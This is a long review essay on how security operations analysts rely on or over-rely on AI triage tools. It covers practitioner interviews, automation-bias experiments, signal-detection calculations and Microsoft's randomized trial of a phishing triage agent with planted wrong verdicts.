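Analysts rarely used the Companion until the researchers changed how it presented evidence. In its first four weeks, analysts used it on just three alerts. It gave the results of its lookups as text, and analysts would not rely on them even when they were correct, because a language model can invent such results. One analyst insisted on repeating every lookup by hand. The researchers then had the Companion attach a screenshot of each source page, and analysts used it on 105 alerts over the next two months.

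Three alerts are too few for a good baseline, and the analysts may also have been getting used to the tool. But Banstola and colleagues' explanation, that people adopt a tool when they can check it with little effort, is plausible. They estimate that the Companion cut its heaviest users' time per alert by 30–50%, compared with the analysts' own estimates for manual work. A screenshot proves that the lookup happened and what it returned, but the analyst still has to judge whether the verdict follows from it.

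### What practitioners say they want

This kind of use depends on which tools are available. The most detailed source on what practitioners want is *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* by Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026), who interviewed 25 people from 17 organisations between January 2025 and April 2026. The group included analysts, engineers, managers and red teamers, who attack their own organisation to test its defences. The interviewers asked each person to suggest uses for language models, rate their impact and feasibility, and draw an ideal workflow. They noted whether each claim came from experience or was imagined.

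In interviews, practitioners described 15 uses for models. They already used models to summarise threat intelligence, draft incident reports, write search queries and train new staff, and they rated such language work as useful and feasible. About half imagined a model that could find anomalies in raw logs, but they doubted it was practical, partly because of the volume of data and the need for predictable alarms.

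Triage fell in between. Practitioners thought a model could usefully compare an alert with similar past alerts, but none reported having a system that did this. Most wanted a model to assist the analyst rather than automate the decision. A common reason was that general-purpose models lack information about what is normal for a particular organisation. One manager's model kept flagging the company's nightly backups as possible data theft because they were large, encrypted transfers in the middle of the night.

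This complaint is partly about missing data, so it could weaken if a model were connected to more of the organisation's systems. Some security chiefs already thought they had no alternative to automation because there were so many alerts. One, at a company with more than 150,000 employees, had deployed a language-model application that triages impossible-travel alerts like the one in the Madrid example.

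Practitioners disagreed more sharply about letting software act on its verdicts. One analyst considered automatic responses too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous, and said a wrongly locked account was "not a big deal" because an administrator could unlock it the next day. Both could be right about different accounts. Locking an office worker out overnight does little harm, but locking the account that runs a hospital's pharmacy system could do a great deal. Whether to automate a response therefore depends on how much harm it could do and how quickly someone can reverse it.

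Earlier research on SOCs dealt largely with false positives. Thurner and colleagues found that people worry less about these and more about missed attacks as they delegate more to a model. One security chief said, "We went from chasing ghosts to missed attacks." This shift makes sense because analysts see a model's false alarms but may never see the alerts it closes. Most of the practitioners therefore wanted models to err towards raising alarms, although analysts would then have to do some of the work that the models had saved them.

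In almost every interview, practitioners rated over-reliance as the most serious of five risks. The other four were invented output, bias, declining performance over time and data leaks. The interviewers had supplied this list, which may have made over-reliance more prominent. The accounts of how over-reliance happens are more informative than the ranking. A SOC manager expected people to skip a review once because the tool had been working well, then skip it again, until the model was making decisions without anyone having agreed to it. A few practitioners admitted that they did not always check a model's output.

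Similarly, people often recommended safeguards they did not have. Almost everyone mentioned retrieval, where software finds relevant documents from the organisation and gives them to the model, but only one person reported using it. Many recommended running models on the organisation's own machines, but 19 of the 25 used commercial cloud services for SOC work. Most also described human review as normal practice. This is harder to verify, and Thurner and colleagues warn that people may have overstated how thoroughly they check.

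Other sources describe a similar attitude. In Boughton and Reid's survey, only 19% of respondents highly trusted AI recommendations, and one trusted AI "for correlation, not for action". More than half had no formal AI training, so some of the distrust may reflect unfamiliarity. *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break* (Nath, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines practitioners' discussions on Reddit. Banstola and colleagues cite it among studies that found substantial use of language models alongside concerns about reliability and checking.

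### All or nothing

The frameworks in the previous section mostly recommend some form of shared work between analysts and automation, and so does much of the security literature. Jack Tilbury and Stephen Flowerday reviewed that literature twice in 2024. For *Automation Bias and Complacency in Security Operation Centers*, they screened 599 articles and kept 48. They concluded that automated tools should show their past reliability, their confidence in each recommendation, and the options they rejected. This advice assumes that an analyst reads and weighs each recommendation.

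Tilbury and Flowerday's second review, *Humans and Automation*, distinguishes the degree of automation, which is how many processes a SOC automates, from the level, which is how much autonomy each process has. (Onnasch and colleagues used "degree" differently.) A SOC could automate many processes slightly or a few completely. Tilbury and Flowerday recommended high levels for well-defined processes and for less severe threats that the SOC understands well, and wanted analysts to manage the ambiguous ones. They thought an organisation would gain little from relying only on analysts or only on automation.

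Tilbury and Flowerday (2025), in *Human-Automation Preferences in Security Operations Centers*, surveyed 720 analysts about how they would like to divide tasks between humans and automation at two stages of incident response. The analysts favoured leaving tasks either entirely to humans or entirely to automation, and showed little desire for the collaborative arrangements in between.

This looks inconsistent with the interviews, where most people wanted help with triage, and with the university SOC, where analysts chose to use a tool that shared the work, but there are several possible explanations.

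One explanation is that sharing a task can leave the analyst worse off. A machine that handles an alert completely saves the analyst work, and an analyst who handles it alone controls the result. But an analyst who approves a machine's verdict has to check its work and take the blame if it is wrong. Banstola and colleagues observe that automation loses its purpose if checking it takes more effort than doing the job by hand. The jump in use after the screenshots arrived fits this explanation well. It would mean that analysts dislike laborious checking rather than collaboration itself.

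Responsibility may matter too. One security chief whom Thurner and colleagues interviewed asked whether the analyst, the SOC manager, the security chief or the vendor would answer for a model's mistake. Responsibility is at least somewhat clearer when a task is fully human or fully automated, and an analyst who shares a task with a model may reasonably suspect that they will be held responsible for its mistakes.

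The findings may also not conflict much, because people may have been thinking about tasks of different sizes. Suppose an analyst wants software to do all the lookups and write the whole report, but wants to decide the verdict alone. Each task is done entirely by the software or entirely by the analyst, but they share the investigation as a whole, which could fairly be called "assistance." In the four-stage model, this analyst wants a high level of automation for acquiring information and a low level for choosing an action.

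Finally, people may have been judging arrangements they had never tried. Analysts have years of experience with manual work and with scripts that run by themselves, but a system that investigates an alert and discusses it with them is fairly new. In the multinational's SOC, analysts came to think better of the companion's tools over a few months as the tools improved.

The first explanation is hard to distinguish from the second and third with a survey alone. A better test would have the same analysts work through alerts in each arrangement, vary how long it takes to check the machine's work, and then ask which arrangement they prefer. If the preference for extremes disappeared when checking was quick, a SOC could fix the problem with better evidence displays. If it persisted, clearer rules on responsibility might help more.

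Analysts' stated preferences are still useful to a designer. They help predict whether people will use a tool at all, and analysts know best which lookups waste their time and which local facts a model lacks. A SOC that ignores these preferences may end up with a working system that hardly anyone opens, as the university's SOC did in the Companion's first month.

Analysts' preferences are poor evidence of which division of work catches more attacks. An analyst soon notices if a tool is slow or raises obvious false alarms, but may never find out that it wrongly closed an alert, so a tool that misses attacks can still be popular. Analysts' comfort with full automation is therefore least informative for the decision that matters most in triage, which is whether to close an alert as harmless.

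Tilbury and Flowerday advise introducing automation gradually so that analysts accept it. That seems reasonable, provided the SOC does not use acceptance as the test for moving to the next step. The SOC manager who worried about skipped reviews also described a gradual process, and each step would have felt comfortable to the people taking it.

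## Why do people over-rely on automation, and how is it measured?

In aviation, psychologists studied the habit of skipping checks on reliable machines long before it became a worry in SOCs. By the 1990s, cockpit computers were calculating routes and diagnosing faults. Mosier, Skitka and colleagues (1998), in *Automation Bias*, had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes missed a problem or gave a wrong indication. Pilots overlooked problems the automation had missed (omission errors) and acted on its wrong indications (commission errors). When explaining their decisions afterwards, they also tended to remember expected warning signs that the simulator had never shown.

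People lose concentration during any long watch, so pilots might have missed some of the same events without automation. *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka's final report to NASA, describes a test of this with 80 students. Each student used a joystick to follow a moving target for eight trials of just over eight minutes. They also had to press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge entered its red zone. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and recommended a response. Skitka told them that the aid could be wrong but the gauges and map were always right. Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six.

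| Average per student | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, out of the 6 events the aid did not announce | 2.44 | 0.18 |
| Correct, out of the 88 events the aid handled properly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| Correct, out of all 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

Students with the aid missed 41% of the unannounced events, compared with 3% for students without it, so ordinary inattention can't explain the difference. Students with the aid also followed 65% of its wrong instructions, and nearly a quarter of them followed all six. These commission errors have no comparison figure because students without the aid had no instructions to follow.

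The aid still improved the total score. On average, the aided students caught between five and six of its twelve errors but mishandled about five of the events it got right. They therefore got almost exactly as many events right as they would have by always following the aid, which was 88.

The students didn't think the aid was infallible. They guessed that it announced about 81% of events, when it actually announced 94%. Students who felt that the aid let them offload responsibility for the map and gauges made more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. However, they answered these questions after the trials, so some may have been describing what they had just done. In a second experiment, Skitka found no significant difference between students working alone and students working with a partner who was also supposed to watch the display.

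### Where attention goes

Researchers had usually treated complacency and automation bias as separate problems. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, reviewed the experiments on both and argued that attention is central to each. They found that complacency occurs when people do several tasks at once and the manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. It affects experts as well as beginners, and simple practice doesn't remove it.

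This would explain how skipping reviews becomes a habit in a SOC, as one manager feared. Checking an agent's verdict takes an analyst ten minutes and usually confirms it, while ten minutes on a half-written incident report produces visible progress. When the agent finally makes a mistake, the analyst may not open the log that contradicts the verdict, or may open it but not take in what it shows because the verdict has already suggested what to expect.

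This account explains why people can follow an aid more than their stated opinion of it would justify. They may know that it makes mistakes but not be checking when it makes one. It also explains why adding a second person may not help, since both people can rely on the machine to do the checking.

Skitka's results only partly fit this explanation. Her students had a demanding manual task, but those with the aid followed the target no better than those without it and found the work no easier. Any attention they took away from the gauges did not noticeably improve their joystick work. The tracking score may have been too crude to detect a small gain, or the students may not have used the spare attention.

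Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, designed an experiment to separate complacency from automation bias. Participants first got used to automation that worked. When it first failed, it gave either wrong advice, to test for automation bias, or no advice, to test for complacency. A SOC needs the same distinction because an analyst who can spot a wrong verdict may still never search for an attack that produced no alert.

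### Compliance and reliance

People also respond differently to an aid's warnings and to its silence. *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (Meyer, 2004) distinguishes compliance, acting when the aid warns, from reliance, relaxing when the aid is silent or indicates that all is well. An analyst complies by dropping other work to investigate a "malicious" verdict, and relies on the agent by leaving its closed alerts unread. Too much compliance leads to commission errors, and too much reliance leads to omission errors.

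*Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (Meyer, 2001) describes the earlier experiment that led to this distinction. Students ran a simulated production process with a warning light. For some of them, the light had no connection with the state of the process, yet they kept responding to it throughout the experiment. They found it particularly hard to ignore when it was part of the display they were judging. Many triage tools put a verdict beside the evidence, so analysts may find a poor verdict similarly hard to ignore.

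Compliance and reliance are partly independent, so an overall rate of agreement with an AI triage system can be misleading. Analysts might dispute a third of its "malicious" verdicts, because false alarms waste their time, but none of its "harmless" ones. The overall rate would then suggest healthy scepticism, even though nobody was looking for missed attacks.

### How much following is rational?

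An aid that is usually right will sometimes lead a sensible person into a mistake. Signal detection theory, a mathematical account of decisions based on noisy evidence, helps to separate these mistakes from bias. Meyer and Kuchar (2020), in *Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids*, apply it to people who have some evidence of their own and also see a yes-or-no verdict from a machine. In slightly simplified notation, their formula is:

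β = ((1 − p) / p) × (F / M)

Here p is the probability that the alert is malicious. F is how much worse a false alarm is than correctly closing a harmless alert, and M is how much worse a miss is than catching an attack. The result, β, is the strength of evidence a person should require before calling the alert malicious. If β is 4, the evidence has to be at least four times as likely to come from a malicious alert as from a harmless one.

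In a queue where 20% of alerts are malicious, the odds against malice are 80 to 20, or 4 to 1. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, β is therefore 4. If an aid then labels one alert "harmless", and 95% of its "harmless" labels are right, the odds against malice for that alert become 95 to 5, or 19 to 1, and β rises to 19. The analyst should therefore demand 4.75 times as much evidence as before. Changing how bad misses are relative to false alarms multiplies both values of β by the same factor, so the increase is still 4.75 times. Meyer and Kuchar point out that the best size for this shift depends only on the quality of the aid.

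A higher threshold means more misses whenever the label is wrong. The increase depends on how well the analyst can tell harmless alerts from malicious ones. The table assumes that the analyst's evidence follows two bell curves, one for each kind of alert, with averages two standard deviations apart.

| | No aid | After a "harmless" label |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence required if a miss and a false alarm are equally bad | 4 | 19 |
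| Attacks missed | 38% | 68% |
| Evidence required if a miss is 100 times as bad | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Attacks missed | 0.5% | 3.4% |

If a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad, a perfectly rational analyst misses 68% of the attacks that the aid has wrongly labelled harmless, compared with 38% when working alone. Suppose a SOC planted such errors and its analysts missed 80% of them. Automation bias would account for only 12 percentage points of the 42-point increase over working alone. The other 30 points come from using a good aid sensibly, and are offset by fewer false alarms on harmless alerts.

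When misses are far more harmful, as is more realistic in security, the rational increase is only about three points. In that case, a team that misses half of its planted attacks has a serious problem and can't excuse it by saying the aid is usually right.

The calculation depends on what "right 95% of the time" means. Above, it means that 95% of the "harmless" labels are correct. A vendor may instead mean that the system correctly labels 95% of harmless alerts and 95% of malicious ones. In a queue of 100 alerts with 20 attacks, that system would label 76 harmless alerts and one attack "harmless". The odds against malice would then be 76 to 1, and the analyst should demand 19 times as much evidence as without the label. The base rate matters too. If only one alert in 10,000 were malicious, a system whose "harmless" labels were right 95% of the time would do worse than chance, and a "harmless"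 label would be a reason for suspicion.

The formula also assumes that the aid and the person have independent evidence about the alert, but in triage the agent and the analyst often read the same logs. If the analyst can see that the agent misread an address, the verdict deserves no weight, however good the agent's record is. Even when the agent reads everything correctly, its verdict adds less if it rests on facts the analyst has already considered.

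### People also follow good aids too little

In experiments, people deviate from this standard in both directions. Douer and Meyer (2019), in *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, asked 60 students to act as factory inspectors. The students judged from the length of a rectangle whether an item was defective, and a red or green light showed an aid's classification. Two in five items were defective. A correct decision earned one point, rejecting a good item lost one, and passing a defective item lost two. A false alarm was therefore two points worse than the right answer and a miss three points worse, so β without an aid is 1.5 × 2/3, or 1.

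The better of the two aids caught 87% of the defects, and 91% of its green lights were correct. Students who could barely tell the rectangles apart should have relied on it heavily, moving their cutoff by 3.9 standard deviations between a red light and a green one, but they moved it by only 2.0. They ended up worse at telling good items from bad than if they had ignored the rectangles and followed the light.

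Meyer and Kuchar found the same pattern in several earlier experiments, in which people gave too little weight to good aids and too much to worthless ones. People adjust in the right direction but not far enough, which psychologists call "sluggish beta".

Skitka's students followed their aid too much, while Douer and Meyer's followed theirs too little. One likely reason is that checking the aid was harder for Skitka's students, who had to take their attention off a moving target to read a gauge. Douer and Meyer's students had one rectangle to judge and half a minute to look at it. The experiments differed in many other ways, but the contrast fits Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on competing tasks. It suggests that the same analyst might dispute a correct automated verdict on a quiet morning and accept a wrong one on a busy night.

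Looking at a gauge could hurt tracking, which also makes it harder to judge whether following the aid was rational. The gauges were never wrong, so any student who read one knew the right answer and had no evidence to weigh. Whether looking was worthwhile depends on how often the aid was wrong and how much a glance hurt tracking, and the experiment did not set a penalty for either kind of error.

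In *The Rationality of Automation Bias in Security Operation Centers*, Tilbury and Flowerday (2024) describe automation bias as over-reliance on automation despite contradictory information. To reduce it, they propose four "critical success factors" for adopting automation, which concern choosing tasks, choosing processes, appraising the automation's performance and training analysts. They want experienced analysts to remain central to the SOC's work.

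The signal-detection account makes their description of the bias more exact. An analyst who closes an alert despite contradictory information may be acting rationally if that information is weak and the aid is reliable. For instance, a sign-in from an unfamiliar browser is only weak evidence of an intruder, because people often change browsers. The analyst shows bias only if the contrary evidence was strong enough to outweigh the aid's verdict. Analysts and managers can't judge this without knowing how often the aid's "harmless" verdicts are right, so performance appraisal is probably the most important of the four factors.

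### Measuring over-reliance

The most direct test is to plant errors in the aid's verdicts and compare people who see them with people who judge the same cases without any verdict. If aided analysts miss 40% of planted attacks, the attacks may just be hard to recognise, and only the unaided group's misses can rule that out. Skitka's figures of 41% and 3% are convincing because they include this comparison. To measure bias in the strict sense, a researcher would also have to subtract the extra misses that a rational person would make when using the aid.

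Planted errors can't measure people's reliance on automation without changing it. If a SOC's agent wrongly closes one alert in 1,000, testing an analyst at that rate would take a very large number of alerts. Planting an error in every 20 alerts instead risks the loss of trust that Bainbridge warned about, and later results won't describe normal work. The most informative result is therefore each person's response to the first error, which can't be repeated.

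Switch rates measure reliance without an unaided group, because each person's first answer serves as the comparison. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), people answered a question, saw an AI's answer and then decided again. The paper's switch rate is the share of disagreements in which the person adopts the AI's answer. It defines over-reliance as the switch rate when the AI is wrong, and under-reliance as the rate of refusing to switch when the AI is right. In the study of medical diagnosis, doctors with high trust in the AI accepted 26% of its wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when trust was lower. Doctors with low trust rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise.

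This is a good way to see both kinds of mistake together, but it requires people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's, which few triage tools do. An analyst who reads the verdict first may never form an independent opinion. The measure also leaves out cases where the person and the AI made the same mistake from the start. Some switches to a wrong answer are also reasonable. The AI gave a confidence level with each diagnosis, and an unsure doctor could sensibly defer to a diagnosis given with 90% confidence, even though one in ten such diagnoses would be wrong.

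A third approach records information sampling, meaning which evidence people look at before they decide. It is the best measure of complacency, which can be present even when every verdict is right. In the university SOC described earlier, a record of which screenshots analysts opened would have helped to show whether they checked the 38 "harmless" drafts they accepted. It would not have been conclusive, since an analyst can open a screenshot and barely read it, or recognise a familiar false alarm without opening anything. Researchers also need to decide how much checking the system's error rate warrants before they can say that analysts checked too little.

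These measures can give different results for the same mistake. Suppose two analysts see the São Paulo sign-in with the agent's wrong "harmless" label. One closes the alert at once. The other looks up the address, sees that it belongs to an unknown hosting company, and closes the alert anyway. A planted-error test would count a miss for each analyst, but sampling data would flag only the first. A switch rate couldn't be measured for either, because neither gave an answer before seeing the label.

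The remaining method is to ask people, but both of these analysts might honestly report that they usually check the agent's work. Srinivasan and Thomason treat trust as a belief and reliance as behaviour, and a person's reliance can differ from their trust. Skitka's students thought their aid was less reliable than it was, and still followed most of its wrong instructions. If researchers had asked them only how reliable they thought the aid was, they would have concluded that the students trusted it too little. The pilots who remembered warning signs that had never appeared would also have been unreliable sources on their own checking.

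Automation bias is especially hard for people to report because they usually don't notice it. Analysts who follow a wrong verdict believe it is right at the time, and they can't report the mistake if they never find out. A 2025 study in the ACM journal *Digital Threats* gives a figure of 47% for automation bias, based on self-reports. That figure is not the share of wrong verdicts that analysts accept, which could be much higher or lower.

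## What happens when analysts are shown a wrong AI verdict?

The most direct evidence comes from Microsoft's trial of its own phishing triage agent. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025), 167 professional security analysts sorted emails that employees had reported as suspicious. Some analysts saw the agent's verdicts and some didn't, and two verdicts in each queue were deliberately wrong.

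### How the trial worked

Bono started with a random sample of 93 emails that Microsoft employees had reported. Expert graders judged 11 of them malicious and 82 harmless, and the agent agreed with the graders on all 93. Because the agent made no mistakes, the trial couldn't use this sample alone to measure how analysts respond to wrong verdicts.

Bono planted ten misses and five false alarms. The misses were attacks that the agent had caught. Bono changed the verdict to "not malicious" and replaced the agent's explanation with a generic one that suited the email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message got the explanation that the agent had written for a genuine one. The false alarms were harmless emails with a "malicious" verdict. None of the false explanations obviously contradicted its email.

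The trial had three groups, and each analyst worked through 25 emails. Four were attacks that the agent had flagged, 19 were harmless emails that it had cleared, one was a planted false alarm and one was a planted miss. The agent's apparent precision and recall were therefore both 80%, close to what Microsoft had measured internally on large samples.

| Group | Analysts | Order of the queue | What they saw of the agent |
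|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 52 | Random | Nothing |
| Blind | 59 | The 5 flagged emails first, then the 20 cleared ones | Nothing |
| Aware | 56 | The same as the Blind group | A verdict and an explanation for each email |

The Aware analysts also learned that about 80% of the agent's "malicious" verdicts and about 95% of its "not malicious" verdicts were right. Both figures were exactly true of their queue, which is better information than most SOCs could give their analysts.

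For each email, analysts could open a folder with screenshots, the message text, a list of links and any attachments. The Aware group's folder also contained the agent's explanation, but the verdict was on the main screen, so an analyst could read it and answer without opening the folder. Analysts could not change an answer after submitting it.

Analysts earned four points for correctly identifying an attack and one for correctly clearing a harmless email. Bono ranked them by points and by speed, multiplied the two percentiles, and paid $85 to the top tenth and $35 to most of the others. Bono excluded 13 people who scored below 40%, which is worse than guessing, and reports that this did not change the overall findings.

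### A faster queue, mostly because of the filter

The product closes emails it classifies as harmless, which Bono calls the "resolve-benign" protocol. Nobody in the trial worked under this protocol. The Aware analysts judged all 25 emails, and Bono then calculated how they would have done if they had seen only the flagged ones.

On this calculation, they found up to 6.5 times as many attacks per minute as the Control group. Bono applied the same filter to the Blind group's answers to see how much of the gain came from the filter alone.

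| Attacks among reported emails | Agent's precision and recall | Attacks found per minute, compared with Control | Share of the gain due to filtering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11.8% | 100% | 6.5 times | 83% |
| 11.8% | 80% | 5.0 times | 78% |
| 20% | 100% | 4.0 times | 87% |
| 20% | 80% | 3.1 times | 83% |

These are large gains even in the last row. But the 6.5 figure depends on the agent never making a mistake, an assumption based on a sample of only 11 attacks. An agent that misses one attack in five would have about a 9% chance of catching all 11. The agent's accuracy was near 80% in Microsoft's larger samples, so 5.0 is probably the fairer figure.

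The measure also leaves out attacks that the filter discards. It divides the number of attacks analysts find by the time they spend on flagged emails, without accounting for the agent's recall. An agent that discarded half of all attacks would get the same score as one that discarded none, provided its "malicious" verdicts were equally precise.

Bono reports recall, the share of attacks caught, separately. With a perfect agent, filtering raised that share from 79% to 88%. With an agent whose own recall was 80%, it fell from 79% to 70%. After adjusting for analysts' experience, the estimated drop was 4 points and not statistically significant, so Bono concludes that the extra productivity comes without a loss of protection.

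This conclusion is too strong. One of the trial's stated questions was whether recall would stay within about 3 points of manual work, and even the adjusted estimate is outside that range. A trial of this size could easily fail to detect a drop that mattered. The gain in precision is much clearer. Precision rose from 42% to 88% with the less accurate agent, because analysts working alone flagged a lot of harmless mail.

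### How analysts responded to the planted errors

The next table covers the whole queue, including the emails the real product would have closed. The Control column shows how analysts judged the same kinds of email without seeing a verdict.

| The email | The agent's verdict | Aware analysts who called it malicious | Control analysts who called it malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | Malicious | 88% | 82% |
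| Harmless | Malicious (planted error) | 54% | 48% |
| Attack | Not malicious (planted error) | 54% | 83% |
| Harmless | Not malicious | 14% | 35% |

Analysts who saw a false "not malicious" verdict missed 46% of those attacks, compared with 17% for analysts who saw no verdict, a statistically significant gap of 29 points. With false "malicious" verdicts, 54% of the Aware group and 48% of the Control group wrongly called the email an attack, but that difference is not significant.

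Bono concludes that analysts don't just accept the agent's "malicious" verdicts without checking them, and points out that the Aware group spent 53% more time than the Control group on malicious emails. This explanation is plausible, because a "malicious" verdict gives an analyst something to investigate, while a "not malicious" verdict leaves less reason to keep looking. It also fits the earlier distinction between compliance and reliance.

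But each analyst saw only one planted error of each kind, and the groups had just over 50 people, so the estimates are imprecise. The effect of false "malicious" verdicts could plausibly be anything from about 13 points fewer mistakes to 25 points more. For false "not malicious" verdicts, the gap could plausibly be as small as 12 points or as large as 46. The trial is therefore good evidence that false "not malicious" verdicts mislead analysts, but only weak evidence that false "malicious" ones don't.

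Some of the 29 points may also be due to the order of the emails rather than the verdict. The Control group could meet the planted miss anywhere in the queue, but the Aware group met it somewhere in the last 20 emails, where everything else was harmless. By then, some of the Aware group may have been tired or have stopped expecting attacks. The Blind group had the same order as the Aware group but no verdicts, so its results could separate the two effects. However, Bono compares only the Aware and Control groups on the planted errors.

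Whether the Aware analysts followed the agent too much depends on how bad a missed attack is. Under the trial's scoring, an analyst who accepted all 20 "not malicious" verdicts would have earned 19 points on those emails. The Aware group's answers were worth about 18.5 points on average and the Control group's about 15.7. Following the agent was therefore the fastest strategy and close to the best one, so much of the 46% may be rational reliance rather than bias.

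The trial valued catching an attack four times as much as correctly clearing a harmless email. If that ratio were above about 14, the Control group's answers on those 20 emails would have been better than the Aware group's. In a SOC, the ratio is probably often far above 14, because a breach does so much more damage than a false alarm.

### Should anyone review what the agent clears?

Bono uses the same results to defend the filter. Analysts mostly agree with the agent's "not malicious" verdicts, so showing them those emails has "little benefit" and takes up their time.

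However, even the analysts who saw the wrong verdict caught 54% of the planted misses, all of which would have gone uncaught under the filter. The benefit of a review therefore depends on how many attacks the agent clears and how long it takes to find them.

The trial's timings help with the second part, but Bono's table seems to label minutes as seconds. It gives the Aware group's averages as 2.8 seconds for a malicious email and 1.8 seconds for a harmless one, which is too short to review an email. It also gives 50.5 for the full set. This seems to be the time for a whole queue, since five malicious and 20 harmless emails at those averages come to 50. All three figures make sense as minutes. On that reading, the Control group averaged 1.9 minutes for malicious emails and 2.4 for harmless ones.

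Suppose employees report 1,000 emails, of which 118 are attacks, and the agent's precision and recall are both 80%. The agent flags 118 emails, of which 94 are attacks. It clears the remaining 882, including the other 24 attacks. The table applies the trial's rates to three ways of dividing the work.

| What analysts review | Attacks caught, out of 118 | Harmless emails called malicious | Analysts' time |
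|---|---|---|---|
| Only the flagged emails | 83 | 13 | 5 hours |
| The cleared emails too, with the verdict visible | 96 | 133 | 32 hours |
| The cleared emails too, with the verdict hidden | 103 | 313 | 40 hours |

Of the 24 cleared attacks, analysts who can see the verdict catch about 13, and analysts who can't see it catch about 20.

The first five hours are best spent on the emails the filter flags. Analysts find an attack about every four minutes among those emails, compared with one every two hours among the cleared ones. A team with only five hours should follow Bono's advice.

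Spending two hours to find each attack may still be worth the money. If an analyst's hour costs $60, as in the earlier example, and each extra false alarm takes another ten minutes to resolve, reviewing the cleared emails with the verdict visible costs about $220 per attack found. At IBM's average of $4.88 million per breach, this is worthwhile if a missed attack has more than about a 1 in 22,000 chance of causing an average breach. The employee who reported the email is presumably already suspicious of it, so the danger is mainly to colleagues who received the same message and didn't report it.

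Analysts' tendency to agree with the agent is also an odd reason to skip the review, because a SOC can hide the verdict if seeing it makes people worse at finding the agent's mistakes. In this example, analysts who don't see the verdict find seven more attacks, but they take another eight hours and raise 180 more false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the SOC. A small team might prefer to leave the verdicts visible, or to review only a sample of the cleared emails with the verdicts hidden.

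Both 13 and 20 are probably too high. The planted misses were attacks the agent had recognised, and the Control group found them about as easy as the others. Emails that do fool the agent may fool people too. Fewer than 3% of the cleared emails in the example are attacks, compared with 20% of the emails in the trial, and people tend to overlook things they rarely see.

Analysts also have less reason to read everything as the agent improves. Bono tested it before its general release and expected it to get better. If its recall were 95%, it would clear only six attacks in the example, and analysts who could see the verdict would find about three of them, spending eight or nine hours for each one found. A SOC would struggle to justify spending that time to read every email. But the SOC can't tell whether recall is 80% or 95% unless somebody checks a sample of what the agent clears.

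### How far the trial's results carry over

Microsoft makes the agent and ran the trial, so it had an interest in a good result. But the trial included planted errors, which vendors' evaluations often lack, and Bono published the finding about missed attacks along with the favorable ones. Microsoft's influence is easier to see in the interpretation than in the data, since a result that could have been a warning about the agent's verdicts became an argument for letting it close emails on its own.

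The analysts used an agent that was new to them for a single session of about 50 minutes, which is too short for skipped checks to become a habit. They also had only one task, so analysts juggling other work on a busy shift might miss more than they did in the trial.

In other ways, a SOC's own staff might do better than these analysts, who came from outside Microsoft and were judging mail from a company they didn't know. A SOC's staff would recognise genuine suppliers and internal newsletters, and might notice a fake one more easily. A missed attack would also matter more to them than losing four points. The 46% suggests that the problem is large, but a SOC's own figure may not be similar.

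Analysts with less than a year of experience had recall 8 to 9 points higher than more experienced analysts. Bono suggests this is because junior analysts spend more of their working day on reported phishing. Practice at this task may therefore matter more than years in security.

### Reliable tools and less checking

The other experiments on security tasks are smaller or less directly relevant. Most used students, and unlike the Microsoft trial, none combined professional analysts, planted errors and an unaided comparison group. They are more useful as evidence about checking and trust.

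*Trust and Complacency in Cyber Security* (Cain, 2016), a master's thesis at San José State University, measured how much evidence people looked at when a detector helped them search a list of network events for attacks. The 101 participants, first-year psychology students with no experience of intrusion detection, could click on any event to see more information. The detector missed 40% of the attacks for one group and 2.75% for the other.

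Students with the unreliable detector made about 397 clicks on average, and those with the reliable one made about 188. Reliability alone explained about a fifth of the variation in clicking. It isn't clear that students with the reliable detector checked too little, although Cain calls the reduction complacency. Their detector's misses were about 15 times rarer, but they still clicked about half as much as the other group, so they may have been checking more than enough for the errors that remained.

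The students' results are inconclusive. Those with the reliable detector were somewhat better at finding attacks, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the detector never failed unexpectedly in a way that would have revealed a lack of checking. Because the network was simulated, the students also had no reason to fear missing an attack. Cain acknowledges that they may have thought it reasonable to accept a few misses in exchange for an easier task.

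Students rated the reliable detector as less trustworthy than the unreliable one, even though they checked it less. Cain suggests that they had spent too little time on the task to form an opinion, or had not understood that the detector was separate from the list of events. The training may have added to the confusion. One slide, for example, described the alerts as 60% reliable, then showed that relying on them alone would find 387 attacks and miss 39, a success rate of 91%.

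David Schuster, who served on Cain's thesis committee, ran a similar experiment with different results. In Brown, Christensen and Schuster (2017), *An investigation of trust in a cyber security tool*, undergraduates monitored a simplified network with a software agent that was 60%, 80% or 100% reliable. As the agent's reliability increased, their trust in it rose but their performance fell.

At 100% reliability there was no wrong advice to follow, so automation bias can't explain why these students did worse. They might have stopped paying attention or overruled an agent that was always right. Another of Schuster's students, Cooke (2019), later tested 172 psychology students with detectors that were 60%, 80% or 95% reliable in *A Comparative Study of the Influence of Level of Automation and Reliability*. Cooke found no differences in their performance or in their awareness of what was happening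 on the network.

These three studies give a SOC little basis for choosing a level of reliability. Their results are only loosely consistent, and beginners may do badly at intrusion detection for reasons unrelated to automation. In Cain's experiment, for example, both groups were on average worse than their detectors at telling attacks from harmless events. The finding about clicks seems most likely to apply to professionals, because they have at least as much reason to save time. It is also based on what people did rather than on their trust ratings, which moved in opposite directions in the two experiments.

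### Being told about errors and experiencing them

The Aware analysts in the Microsoft trial learned the agent's accuracy from a sentence on the screen. Some evidence suggests that reading about a system's accuracy affects what people think more than what they do. Chen, Mishler and colleagues (2018), in *The description-experience gap in the effect of warning reliability on user trust*, ran two experiments in which participants judged emails with the help of a phishing detector. The researchers varied the detector's reliability, whether participants read a description of that reliability, and whether they got feedback on their decisions.

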